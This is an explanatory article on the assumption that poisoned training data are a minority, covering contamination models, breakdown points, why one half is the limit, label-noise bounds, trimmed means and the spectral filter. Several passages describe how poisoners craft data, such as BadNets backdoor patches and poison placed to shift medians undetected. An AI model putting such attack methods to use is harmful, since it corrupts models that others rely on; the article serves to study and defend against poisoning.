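# The assumption that poisoned training data are a minority

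## What does it mean to assume that poisoned data are a minority?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. Developers gather training examples from web pages, users, contractors and other organisations, often far too many to read, and anyone who can add or change examples has some influence over what the model learns. A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker has added or altered to gain that influence. Defenders seldom know which samples are poisoned, so many defences assume that they make up less than half of the training data, and often no more than a limit the defender fixes in advance. The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when some of the data are wrong, where one half is the most contamination an estimator can tolerate without further knowledge.

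Some attackers poison data to ruin the model as a whole. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls this availability poisoning and traces it to the earliest known attacks, on a worm-signature generator in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. In the spam case, Nelson and colleagues wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on this spam began to flag legitimate mail, which makes a spam filter useless.

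Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few inputs the attacker picks, while the model works as usual on the rest. Backdoor poisoning plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the trigger. Gu and colleagues built the first such attack, BadNets, in 2017. They put a small patch on some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice, and the classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, divides the field in the same way and lists cases from outside the laboratory, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its users.

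### A share of what?

The contamination fraction, ε, is the true share of poisoned samples in the data under discussion, so readers need to know which data those are. If an attacker adds m poisoned samples to n clean ones, ε = m/(n + m), but many researchers report m/n, the poison as a percentage of the clean data. The difference is trivial at low levels (adding 10 samples to 1,000 gives 1% by m/n and 0.99% by m/(n + m)) but matters at high levels. An attacker who adds 600 samples to 1,000 has a "60% poisoning rate" but has contributed only 37.5% of the data. If the attacker alters existing samples instead, the total does not grow, and ε is the number altered divided by the size of the dataset.

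The poisoned share can also be measured within part of the data, such as a single class. If an attacker adds 6,000 images labelled "truck" to a dataset of 50,000 images in ten equal classes, poisoned samples make up about 11% of the dataset but 55% of the truck class. A defence that examines one class at a time then faces a poisoned majority in that class. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), which describes an attack on malware detectors, tests filters that remove the 5% most suspicious samples from each class. If all the poison were in one of ten equal classes, such a filter could remove poison amounting to at most 0.5% of the dataset.

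In federated learning, where many clients such as phones or hospitals train a shared model by sending updates to a server, the natural unit to count is the client. Suppose an attacker runs 60 of 100 clients with 10 samples on each, and the 40 honest clients hold 1,000 samples each. Only 1.5% of the samples are poisoned, but the attacker has a majority if the server weights all clients equally. In a text corpus, the poisoned share similarly depends on whether one counts documents or tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. A hundred poisoned documents of 10,000 tokens among 9,900 clean ones of 500 tokens are 1% of the documents but about 17% of the tokens.

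### What the attacker can see and change

Two attackers with the same ε can differ a good deal in strength. In Huber contamination, each sample comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε, so the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. The attacker may know both P and the defender's algorithm, but must choose Q before the data are drawn and cannot pick out clean samples to delete. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out that the number of poisoned samples among N equals εN only on average, with no cap. At ε = 0.4, a set of nine samples has a 27% chance of containing a poisoned majority, while for a thousand samples the chance is negligible.

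In adaptive contamination, the attacker inspects n clean samples, then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. Here εn is a hard limit on the number of bad samples. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) call this model "strong contamination" in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. Their definition also requires 0 < ε < 1/2, so the minority assumption is a premise of the theory they build on it.

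This attacker is the stronger one because it can choose which clean samples to destroy. Diakonikolas and Kane give an extreme case: a family of distributions in which one value recurs in the data and equals the mean, so anyone who sees a value twice knows the mean. An attacker who deletes every copy of that value leaves nothing to learn the mean from. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that, in tests between two distributions, an adaptive attacker can imitate one who, like Huber's, commits in advance, after a slight rescaling of ε.

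How much the adaptive attacker's extra strength matters depends on the task. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, compared this attacker with an oblivious one, who fixes the poisoned points before the clean data exist. To estimate the mean of high-dimensional Gaussian data, the defender needs about as many samples against either. To test whether the mean is zero or at least a distance α from zero, when the dimension d is very large, the defender needs on the order of dε³/α⁴ samples against the oblivious attacker and dε²/α⁴ against the adaptive one, ignoring logarithmic factors. The oblivious case thus takes fewer samples by a factor of 1/ε, which is a hundredfold at ε = 0.01. The test that achieves this reduction is too slow to run at scale, though, and they give evidence that no fast test can achieve it.

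Comparing oblivious and adaptive attackers helps show whether a developer gains anything by keeping a training set secret. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, conclude that secrecy helps little. They prove that a defender can turn any method that withstands an oblivious attacker into one that withstands an adaptive one, by collecting polynomially more data and running the method on a random subsample. However, their bound grows with the fourth power of the original sample size, so a method that needs a thousand samples could need something like a trillion. Because the conversion requires more data, the two attackers remain different for a defender whose dataset is already fixed.

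### The breakdown point

Contamination models specify what the attacker may do. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can push its estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For a finite sample of n observations, Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, define it as k/n, where k is the smallest number of observations whose replacement with arbitrary values can move the estimate without limit.

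Suppose someone weighs an object nine times and gets 46, 47, 48, 49, 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54 grams. The mean and the median, which is the middle value in order of size, are both 50. An attacker then replaces the lowest readings, one at a time, with 1,000,000.

| Readings replaced | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 111,156 | 51 |
| 4 | 444,473 | 54 |
| 5 | 555,579 | 1,000,000 |

An attacker can move the mean any distance by replacing one reading, so its breakdown point is 1/9 here and approaches zero as the sample grows. Replacing four readings cannot move the median outside the range of the genuine readings, because five of the nine are still genuine. With a fifth replacement, the attacker can set the median to any value. For n readings, the median's breakdown point is ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is 5/9 in the example and approaches one half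 in large samples. Some statisticians instead define the breakdown point as the largest share of bad readings an estimator can tolerate, which is ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋/n for the median. Po-Ling Loh uses this definition in course notes from 2025, and it gives 4/9 in the example.

The attacker in the table benefited from seeing the data, which let them choose to overwrite the lowest readings. This moves the median up through the genuine readings, to as high as 54. If the attacker had overwritten the four highest readings instead, the median would have stayed at 50.

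The largest honest reading is 54. A median that high has not broken down, but it is no longer a good estimate. Frank Hampel, who introduced the breakdown point, gives a rule of thumb in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005). A simple linear approximation to the effect of contamination is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point, and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. For the median, that means roughly 12% and 25% bad data. Closer to the limit, small additions of bad data can do much more harm than the approximation predicts.

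### From stray errors to attackers

Statisticians developed most of these ideas to deal with mistakes. Accounts usually start with John Tukey's 1960 paper on contaminated distributions. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, writes that Tukey was apparently the first to recognise how badly some standard procedures react to minor departures from their assumptions, even ones too small to detect in the data. Huber introduced the mixture model in 1964. Hampel, influenced by Hodges's earlier work on tolerance of extreme values, included the breakdown point in his 1968 thesis and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). His definition concerned the limit of ever larger samples. Donoho in 1982, and Donoho and Huber in 1983, supplied the finite-sample version that the nine weighings illustrate.

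Guarantees against errors also apply to attacks, because the breakdown point is defined by the worst case. It covers every possible replacement of the data, so a guarantee against the unluckiest typing errors also holds against deliberate sabotage. Statisticians noticed this too. Huber and Ronchetti's textbook *Robust Statistics* includes a section called "Malicious versus Stochastic Breakdown", according to the contents list given by the Mathematical Association of America. Computer scientists had been modelling malicious errors explicitly since Leslie Valiant's model of malicious noise in 1985. A later "nasty noise" model lets the adversary corrupt a share of both the samples and their labels. Diakonikolas and Kane describe strong contamination as its counterpart for unlabelled data, and they name data poisoning among the reasons for studying strong contamination.

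Poisoning differs from the ordinary errors studied in robust statistics in both how much data is corrupted and what damage results. A laboratory can learn its rate of typing errors from past records, and adopting a better estimator will not raise that rate. The share of data an attacker poisons depends on access and money, and an attacker who knows how much poisoned data a defence can tolerate has a reason to exceed that amount. The breakdown point is the contamination fraction at which an estimate can become arbitrarily wrong, which fairly describes a ruined spam filter. But a backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, so a model can acquire one at a contamination fraction far below any breakdown point.

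### Three assumptions under one name

When researchers write that poisoned data are a minority, they may mean that the poisoned fraction ε is below one half, below a known number, or tiny. Each meaning requires something different of the defender.

Strictly, the minority assumption is only that the poisoned share of the data, ε, is less than 1/2. It doesn't include an estimate of ε, and some methods don't need one. For example, one can compute the median of the nine readings without knowing how many are bad.

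Many defences need an assumed bound b, the defender's figure for the most contamination there could be, to decide how much data to discard or distrust. Knowing that ε is under one half does not help much in choosing between b = 5% and b = 40%. If a filter removes the 50 most suspicious of 1,000 samples and 80 are poisoned, at least 30 poisoned samples remain even when the filter ranks every sample perfectly. If only 10 are poisoned, the filter discards at least 40 clean samples. The minority assumption holds in both cases. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) criticises several existing defences because the proportion to reject is hard to estimate in practice, and relying on it leads to the loss of more genuine points. Canonne and colleagues treat the assumption that ε is known as harmless, since for a given number of samples an algorithm can compute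 the largest ε it could tolerate and use that value. This is fine for their theorem, but a defender who does the same learns only how much contamination the method could tolerate, not how much the data contain.

The claim that ε is very small mostly concerns accuracy. Diakonikolas and Kane show that no estimator of a Gaussian mean can reduce its worst-case error below a constant multiple of ε, however many samples it has, even under Huber contamination. If the defender knows only that the clean data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the unavoidable error is on the order of σ√ε. Ignoring constants, that is 0.1σ at ε = 0.01 and 0.6σ at ε = 0.36. Both values of ε satisfy the minority assumption, but the estimate at 0.36 may well be too rough to use. Huber thought that statisticians had come to overrate breakdown points in regression. He called uncritical insistence on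 a breakdown point close to 50% just as foolish as uncritical use of a procedure that breaks down below 5%.

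## Why is one half the limit?

Suppose 1,000 weighings of one object give 500 readings near 50 grams and 500 near 80 grams. Either the object weighs 50 grams and an attacker made up the readings near 80, or it weighs 80 grams and the attacker made up the readings near 50. Both explanations fit the readings equally well, so no analysis of the readings can show which is right.

The general proof works the same way. Let A and B be any two candidates for the clean distribution. If A is the true one, the attacker replaces half of the samples with draws from B. If B is the true one, the attacker replaces half with draws from A. Either way, the defender receives a shuffled dataset drawn half from A and half from B, so any given dataset is as likely in one case as in the other. An estimator is a rule that turns a dataset into an answer, so it gives the same answer whether A or B is true. That answer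 must miss the mean of A or the mean of B by at least half the distance between them, and the attacker can choose B to make this distance as large as they like. More samples do not help, because they come from the same half-and-half mixture, and neither does more computing power.

An attacker who controls more than half of the data can do the same by leaving the excess over half honest. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, therefore assume that no estimation method gives a meaningful answer when half or more of the data are contaminated. But if 501 of the 1,000 weighings are honest, a defender who assumes that the poisoned data are a minority can pick the larger cluster and be right.

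Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, reach the same limit without using probability. Their proof covers translation-equivariant estimators, such as the mean and the median, for which adding a constant to every reading adds the same constant to the estimate. In an example adapted from theirs, the six readings are 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8. One attacker raises the last three by λ, and another instead lowers the first three by λ. Each reading in the second attacker's list is λ lower than the corresponding reading in the first's, so the two estimates differ by exactly λ. At least one of them is therefore λ/2 or more away from the estimate for the original six. Since λ can be any size, altering three of the six readings is enough to break every estimator of this kind.

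### When two distributions become indistinguishable

An attacker who controls less than half of the data can still keep a defender from telling two overlapping distributions apart. Total variation distance measures how much two distributions overlap. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If 50% of a product's honest reviews are positive under distribution A and 60% under distribution B, the distance between them is 0.1.

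Under Huber contamination, an attacker can make A and B indistinguishable exactly when their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, show how the attacker does it. Call the distance t. The two distributions share a common part C with weight 1 − t, and each has a remainder with weight t:

A = (1 − t)C + tA′ and B = (1 − t)C + tB′.

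The attacker uses B′ as poison when A is true and A′ when B is true. If t = ε/(1 − ε), both mixtures equal (1 − 2ε)C + εA′ + εB′. If t is smaller, the attacker needs only some of the poison to make the mixtures match, and can use the same filler for the rest in both cases.

The attacker cannot do better. Suppose adding poison Q₁ to A gives the same mixture as adding poison Q₂ to B. Then (1 − ε)A + εQ₁ = (1 − ε)B + εQ₂, so (1 − ε)(A − B) = ε(Q₂ − Q₁). An event's probabilities under Q₁ and Q₂ differ by at most 1, so its probabilities under A and B differ by at most ε/(1 − ε).

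For the product reviews, a distance of 0.1 corresponds to ε = 1/11, or about 9%. The attacker posts only positive reviews if 50% of honest reviews are positive, and only negative ones if 60% are. The site then shows 54.5% positive reviews in both cases, however many reviews come in.

The bound ε/(1 − ε) is 0.11 at ε = 0.1, 0.43 at ε = 0.3, 0.82 at ε = 0.45 and 1 at ε = 1/2. Two distributions can be at most 1 apart, so at one half the attacker can make any pair indistinguishable. An attacker who can delete clean samples as well as add bad ones has a looser bound, 2ε, because they can move each distribution by ε towards the other. This bound also reaches 1 at one half.

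As ε rises towards one half, telling two distributions apart takes more data. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, analyse a simple test for two candidate distributions. The test finds the event whose probability differs most between the candidates, then picks the candidate whose probability for that event is closer to the observed frequency. It does not need to know ε, and it works whenever the two probabilities differ by more than 2ε. For two distributions with no overlap, their bound puts the sum of the two error probabilities below 1% with about 300 samples at ε = 0.4, and with about 30,000 at ε = 0.49.

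### How the error grows before one half

Chen and colleagues also give a general rule for estimation: the unavoidable error is at least on the order of the largest gap between two answers that the attacker can make indistinguishable. For a Gaussian distribution with unit variance, one can work out the gap exactly. Take two Gaussians with means −x and x. Their total variation distance is 2Φ(x) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives

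Φ(x) = 1/(2(1 − ε)).

At this x, the defender cannot tell a mean of −x from a mean of x. The best estimate is 0, which is wrong by x in both cases.

The median does no worse than this. To push it as far right as possible, the attacker places all the poison to the right of the clean data. Half of the total weight then lies below the mixture's median m, and all of that half is clean, so (1 − ε)Φ(m) = 1/2. This is the same equation, so with enough data no estimator has a smaller worst-case error than the median. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *When does the Tukey Median work?*, derive the median's worst error for symmetric distributions in general, including when the attacker also deletes clean data. The equation for a Gaussian then becomes Φ(x) = 1/2 + ε.

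The table gives the unavoidable error in standard deviations of the clean data, for unlimited samples.

| ε | Error if the attacker only adds poison | Error if the attacker also deletes clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 0.45 | 1.34 | 1.64 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 | 2.33 |

For small ε, the error in the middle column is about 1.25ε. At ε = 0.45, this approximation gives 0.56, less than half the true figure. By comparison, ordinary sampling error typically puts the average of three clean readings off by 0.58 standard deviations, and a single clean reading off by 1. So at 30% contamination, a million samples may locate the mean no better than three clean ones would, and at 40% no better than one.

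The median's error goes to infinity as ε approaches one half, but slowly. According to *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024), the square of the error grows in proportion to log(1/(1 − 2ε)). Even at ε = 0.499, the error is only 2.88 standard deviations. This slow growth depends on the Gaussian's thin tails. For any clean distribution, an attacker who only adds poison can push the median to the 71st percentile of the clean data at ε = 0.3, the 91st at 0.45 and the 98th at 0.49. For a quantity such as income, the 98th percentile is very far above the median.

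A defender who cares about errors of a certain size can look for the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate by that amount. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) studies this quantity. In the earlier example of nine weighings, an attacker can move the median by 3 grams by replacing three of them. If a 3-gram error is unacceptable, the median effectively fails when one third of the data are bad.

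### Random errors in labels

A classifier learns from labeled examples, such as emails marked "spam" or "legitimate". With two possible labels, the simplest model of bad labels, which Angluin and Laird introduced, flips each example's label independently with probability η. At η = 1/2, every label is as likely to be wrong as right, so the labels contain no information about the right answers.

When fewer than half the labels are flipped, better classifiers still agree with more of them. At a flip rate of η, a classifier with true error r disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)r. At η = 0.4, a classifier with 5% true error disagrees with 41% of the labels, and one with 20% true error disagrees with 44%. The better classifier still has the lower rate, as Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, but the gap is 3 percentage points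 instead of the 15 it would be with clean labels. Detecting a gap one fifth as wide takes roughly 25 times as many samples. At η = 0.49 it takes about 2,500 times as many, and at one half the gap disappears. Angluin and Laird proved that efficient algorithms can learn some useful classes of rules at any flip rate below one half.

When more than half of the labels are wrong, they become informative again, provided the defender knows that most are wrong. If 90% are wrong, reversing them all leaves only 10% wrong. But without that knowledge, the defender cannot distinguish a rule whose labels are 90% wrong from the opposite rule whose labels are 10% wrong. As with the weighings, the defender needs the minority assumption to choose between them.

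### Attackers who choose where the errors fall

Random flips are spread evenly over the data, but in Valiant's model of malicious noise, an adversary controls each example with probability ε and can replace both its input and its label. Kearns and Li prove a much stricter limit for this model in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. A method that must work for every distribution of clean inputs can succeed only when ε is less than τ/(1 + τ), where τ is the error rate the defender is willing to accept in the finished classifier. The limit is about 9% for a classifier that is right 90% of the time and just under 1% for one that is right 99% of the time.

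Diochnos gives a short version of the proof with only two kinds of input. Suppose 95% of emails are of a common kind and 5% are of a rare kind. Two candidate rules agree on the common emails and disagree on the rare ones, so a defender who wants an error rate below 5% has to choose the correct rule. An adversary with ε = 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, controls about 476 of 10,000 training examples and turns them all into rare emails with the wrong label. The other 9,524 examples are clean and include about 476 rare emails with the right label. Right and wrong labels for the rare emails are now equally common, so the defender cannot tell which rule is correct.

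The limit is still one half of the examples that bear on the question, which here are only a small part of the dataset. This limit also follows from the condition for indistinguishability, because the two rules produce labelled data at a total variation distance of τ, and solving ε/(1 − ε) = τ gives ε = τ/(1 + τ).

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the limit as 2τ/(1 + 2τ), which is nearly twice as high for small τ. The same argument leads to this figure if the classifier may toss a coin on the rare inputs, because it then gets half of them right whichever rule is true. In both versions, the tolerable contamination is roughly proportional to the target error. Some methods come within a constant factor of the limit. Kearns and Li show that, given enough data, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples works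 when ε is below τ/4, at least when the number of candidate rules is finite.

The limit depends heavily on how much control the attacker has over the inputs. Diochnos shows that if the adversary can change only labels, and only on examples selected at random, learning is no harder than with random flips, and the limit is again one half. A poisoner, however, can usually choose which examples to alter. In a dataset of 10,000 emails with 500 rare ones, flipping the labels of 250 rare emails leaves the rare emails' labels evenly split but changes only 2.5% of the data.

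The strict limit also depends on there being a rare kind of input to attack. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) notes that the limit applies when nothing restricts the distribution of clean inputs. Under suitable restrictions, the paper's algorithm can learn classifiers that divide the inputs with a flat boundary while tolerating a fixed rate of malicious noise, however small the target error.

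### Methods that fail below one half

One half is the limit for the best possible method, and some well-known methods have lower limits. The Tukey median extends the ordinary median to data with several dimensions. It is the point with the greatest depth, where a point's depth is the smallest share of the data on either side of any straight line through it (or any flat surface, in three or more dimensions).

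Suppose the clean data fill a disc evenly and an attacker puts all the poison, a fraction ε of the data, on one distant point. That point has depth ε, because a line through it can leave all the clean data on one side, and the poison on the line counts towards both sides. The centre of the disc has depth (1 − ε)/2, because a line through it can leave only half of the clean data on one side. The two depths are equal at ε = 1/3. When ε is 1/3 or more, the distant point is at least as deep as any other, and the attacker can move it as far away as they like.

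In one dimension the median avoids this by moving slightly towards the poison, to a point with half of the data on either side. The disc has no such point, because a line through any point and the centre cuts the clean data in half. Zhu and colleagues show that the breakdown point falls further, to 1/4, in three or more dimensions if the attacker can also delete clean data. These figures assume that the clean data are symmetric. Without symmetry, the breakdown point in d dimensions is 1/(d + 1), which is about 9% for ten dimensions and 1% for 99. *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (2016) finds that the breakdown point can also be well below 1/3 when there are many dimensions and relatively few samples.

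For symmetric data, the weakness lies in the estimator and not in the problem. Zhu and colleagues describe another method that looks for the symmetric distribution closest to the observed data, and prove that it has a breakdown point of one half in any number of dimensions. Similarly, *Projection depth for functional data* (2025) constructs a median for data in which each observation is a whole curve, and this median also reaches one half. (Whether a computer can find such estimates quickly in high dimensions is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

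In other cases the problem itself lowers the limit below one half. Davies and Gather show that an estimator of spread that rescales with the data has a breakdown point of at most (1 − Δ)/2, where Δ is the largest share of readings with the same value. If 40% of the readings are identical, the limit is 30%. Stretching the data around the repeated value doesn't move those readings, so only the other 60% give any information about scale, and the attacker needs only half of that 60%.

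### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the attacker can make poison that looks exactly like clean data would have looked if the truth were different. The only thing that then distinguishes the clean samples is that there are more of them. Other knowledge, such as a few samples known to be clean, can make one explanation of the data fit better than the other and so lift the limit.

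An estimator can formally have a breakdown point above one half. One that ignores the data and always answers 50 never breaks down. Davies and Gather point out that a defender who knows the range of possible answers can also reach a breakdown point of 1 by keeping the estimate within that range. However, the resulting guarantee can be weak. If an object weighs between 0 and 100 grams, an attacker who controls half of the readings can make the two extremes indistinguishable, so no method can guarantee a smaller error than always answering 50, which is off by at most 50 grams.

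The attacker must also imitate the genuine data closely. In the six-reading example, Davies and Gather change one of the shifted readings by 0.01, so that the two halves no longer match exactly. Their proof then fails, and they note that it is easy to define a translation-equivariant estimator that does not break down, although the median still does. They also give a more realistic example, in which a small set of genuine points lies very close to a straight line. A defender may be able to find the line even if 99% of the data are noise, because random points seldom line up. But an attacker who controls that 99% can arrange the points along 99 other lines, each as straight as the true one and with as many points on it.

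## How do robust estimators use a bound on contamination?

The trimmed mean is the simplest estimator that uses an assumed bound. It sorts the readings, discards the k smallest and the k largest, and averages the rest. With k = 0 it is the ordinary mean, and with k as large as possible it is the median. A defender who assumes that at most a share b of the n readings are bad sets k = bn, because all the bad readings could be at the same end.

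Suppose ten people report salaries of 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 30, 34, 40, 46 and 130 thousand dollars, which average 40. An attacker overwrites the two lowest with 10,000, so ε is 20%.

| Assumed bound b | Cut from each end | Estimate without poison | Estimate with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.0 | 2,035.8 |
| 10% | 1 | 31.3 | 1,291.8 |
| 20% | 2 | 30.3 | 51.3 |
| 30% | 3 | 29.5 | 37.5 |
| 40% | 4 | 29.0 | 37.0 |

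If b is below 20%, at least one false salary stays in the average, and the attacker can move the estimate as far as they like by making that salary larger. They can't do this if b is 20% or more. When at most k salaries are false, at least one of the k + 1 largest is honest, so once the k largest are cut, no remaining salary can exceed the largest honest one. Similarly, no remaining salary can be lower than the smallest honest one. The guarantee therefore requires b to be at least ε.

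Setting b too high can also make the estimate less accurate. If nobody has tampered with the salaries, a defender who assumes 20% reports 30.3 instead of 40, because the cut removes the one very high salary. With symmetric data, the effects of the two cuts roughly cancel, and the main drawback is having fewer readings to average.

Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, cut a few extra readings to deal with extreme honest ones. The defender cuts k = ⌊εn⌋ + ⌈log(4/α)⌉ readings from each end, where α is the accepted chance of failure and the brackets mean rounding down and up. For n = 1,000 readings, ε = 5% contamination and α = 1%, this is 50 + 6 = 56 readings from each end. They prove that the error is the smallest possible, up to a constant factor, and list the need to know ε as a drawback.

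A defender who doesn't know ε can use an upper bound b instead. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, prove that a variant of the trimmed mean has an error of order σ√ε plus ordinary sampling error, where σ is the standard deviation of the clean data. The same guarantee holds with b in place of ε, so a bound four times too high doubles the σ√ε term. The method replaces extreme readings with cut-off values, and the proof uses conservative constants that set each cut-off a little more than a fraction 8b of the readings in from its end. Once b reaches 1/16, or about 6%, the two cut-offs meet in the middle. Oliveira and colleagues' rule does not have this limit and works for any ε below one half if there are enough readings.

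The square root in σ√ε comes from rare, very large values. Suppose 99% of the clean readings are 0, 0.5% are 10σ and 0.5% are −10σ, so the standard deviation is σ. An attacker with ε = 1% can change every 10σ reading to 0. This moves the mean by 0.05σ, and the result looks exactly like a clean sample from a distribution without those high values.

### Why simple methods fail in many dimensions

A training example usually consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a defender could estimate the mean by taking the median of each number separately across all examples. Suppose the clean data have 400 coordinates, each an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attacker places 5% of the data at the point where every coordinate equals 1. This poison looks ordinary in each coordinate, since many clean values are larger than 1, but it pushes each median up by about 0.066.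 By Pythagoras's theorem, the estimate is then 0.066 × √400, or about 1.3, from the true mean, while the plain average is off by only 1.0.

In d dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate gives an error of order ε√d, whereas the smallest possible error, given enough samples, is of order ε regardless of d. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) point out in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, has the same defect.

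Discarding distant points does not help either. *All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (Dalalyan and Minasyan, 2020) shows this with a similar example. Clean Gaussian points in 400 dimensions almost all lie between 18 and 22 from the centre, because small deviations in many coordinates add up. The poison is 20 from the centre. A rule that discards everything beyond 40 removes none of it, and a rule strict enough to remove it would also remove clean points.

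The Tukey median avoids the factor of √d, but the best known algorithms for computing it exactly take time that grows exponentially with the dimension. Lugosi and Mendelson's extension of the trimmed mean to many dimensions has the same problem. Diakonikolas and colleagues' 2016 algorithms were the first to run in polynomial time with an error that does not grow with the dimension.

### How the spectral filter works

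In the 400-dimensional example, the poison stands out when the data are projected onto the diagonal that runs through it. Along that diagonal, the clean points have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so nearly all lie within 4 of the centre, while all the poison is at 20. The defender does not know this direction in advance but can find it from the variance.

To move the overall mean by Δ, a share ε of poison must lie at an average distance of Δ/ε from the clean mean. Points so far out also raise the variance. If the clean data have variance 1 in that direction and the poison is all at one point, the variance of the whole dataset is

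(1 − ε)(1 + Δ²/ε).

In the example, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.05, so the variance along the diagonal is 0.95 × 21, or about 20, instead of 1. Spreading the poison out while keeping the same average distance raises the variance further. A smaller group of outliers has to be farther out to produce the same shift, so it adds more variance. An attacker can avoid adding much variance only by accepting a small Δ.

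The spectral filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues uses this fact. In the version in Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, it works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the data. The covariance matrix gives the variance in every direction.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance, which is the matrix's top eigenvector.
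3. If that variance is close to what clean data would have, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the centre along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are more points than clean data could plausibly produce, and remove the points beyond it.
5. Go back to step 1 with the remaining data.

When the data are known only to have bounded variance, step 4 has no reliable tail to compare them with, so the filter picks the cut-off at random, and points farther out are more likely to be removed. When the variance is well above the clean level, most of the excess comes from poison, and the filter removes more poison than clean data on average. It may still discard many clean points, but with high probability the total number of points it removes is of order εn.

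The 2016 paper also describes a method that reduces the weight of suspicious points instead of removing them. It caps each point's weight at 1/((1 − ε)n) and looks for weights that reduce the variance in every direction. Dalalyan and Minasyan use the same cap. They start from the geometric median, choose the weights that minimize the largest variance around it, take the weighted mean as the new centre, and repeat.

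The filter examines one direction at a time. Deshmukh, Liu and Veeravalli (2021), in *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions*, criticise this approach. They argue that the filter may remove many clean points when two clusters of outliers lie in different directions, each about as far from the centre as the clean points. This affects the filter's accuracy in practice but does not contradict its guarantee, which holds only up to a constant factor.

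### The error rates and what b determines

The filter's accuracy depends on how precisely the defender knows the variance of clean data. If the defender knows only that it is at most σ² in every direction, the filter must tolerate a variance of a few times σ². The attacker can then hide any shift Δ for which Δ²/ε is of order σ², so the error is of order σ√ε.

If the clean data are Gaussian with a known variance of 1, the filter can be stricter, but it has to allow for an attacker who deletes clean points. Deleting the most extreme 5% of clean points in one direction lowers the variance there from 1 to about 0.76. The attacker can then use the 5% of poison to bring the variance back to exactly 1, hiding a shift of about 0.12. For small ε, the attacker can remove variance of order ε log(1/ε). Setting Δ²/ε equal to this gives an error of order ε√log(1/ε). Leaving out constants, the Gaussian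 rate is 0.02 at ε = 1% and 0.15 at 10%, compared with 0.10σ and 0.32σ for bounded variance.

Only slower algorithms seem able to avoid the logarithm against an adaptive attacker. Dalalyan and Minasyan cite a proof that no fast algorithm can avoid it within a broad class, those that use the data only through estimated averages. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that fast algorithms can reach an error of order ε under Huber contamination.

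The Gaussian version of the filter uses b in both its stopping rule and its test for too many distant points. The filter stops when the largest variance is within order b log(1/b) of 1. Setting b too high therefore makes it stop early, with an error of order b√log(1/b) instead of ε√log(1/ε). If b is too low, the guarantee no longer applies. The filter needs on the order of d/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, or about 160,000 for 400 dimensions and 5% contamination.

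The bounded-variance version has a fixed stopping threshold, nine times the variance bound, and its random cut-off does not involve b. But the defender has to know σ instead. A defender who can bound neither the contamination nor the spread of the clean data has no way to tell when to stop. (A later section covers methods that do without b.)

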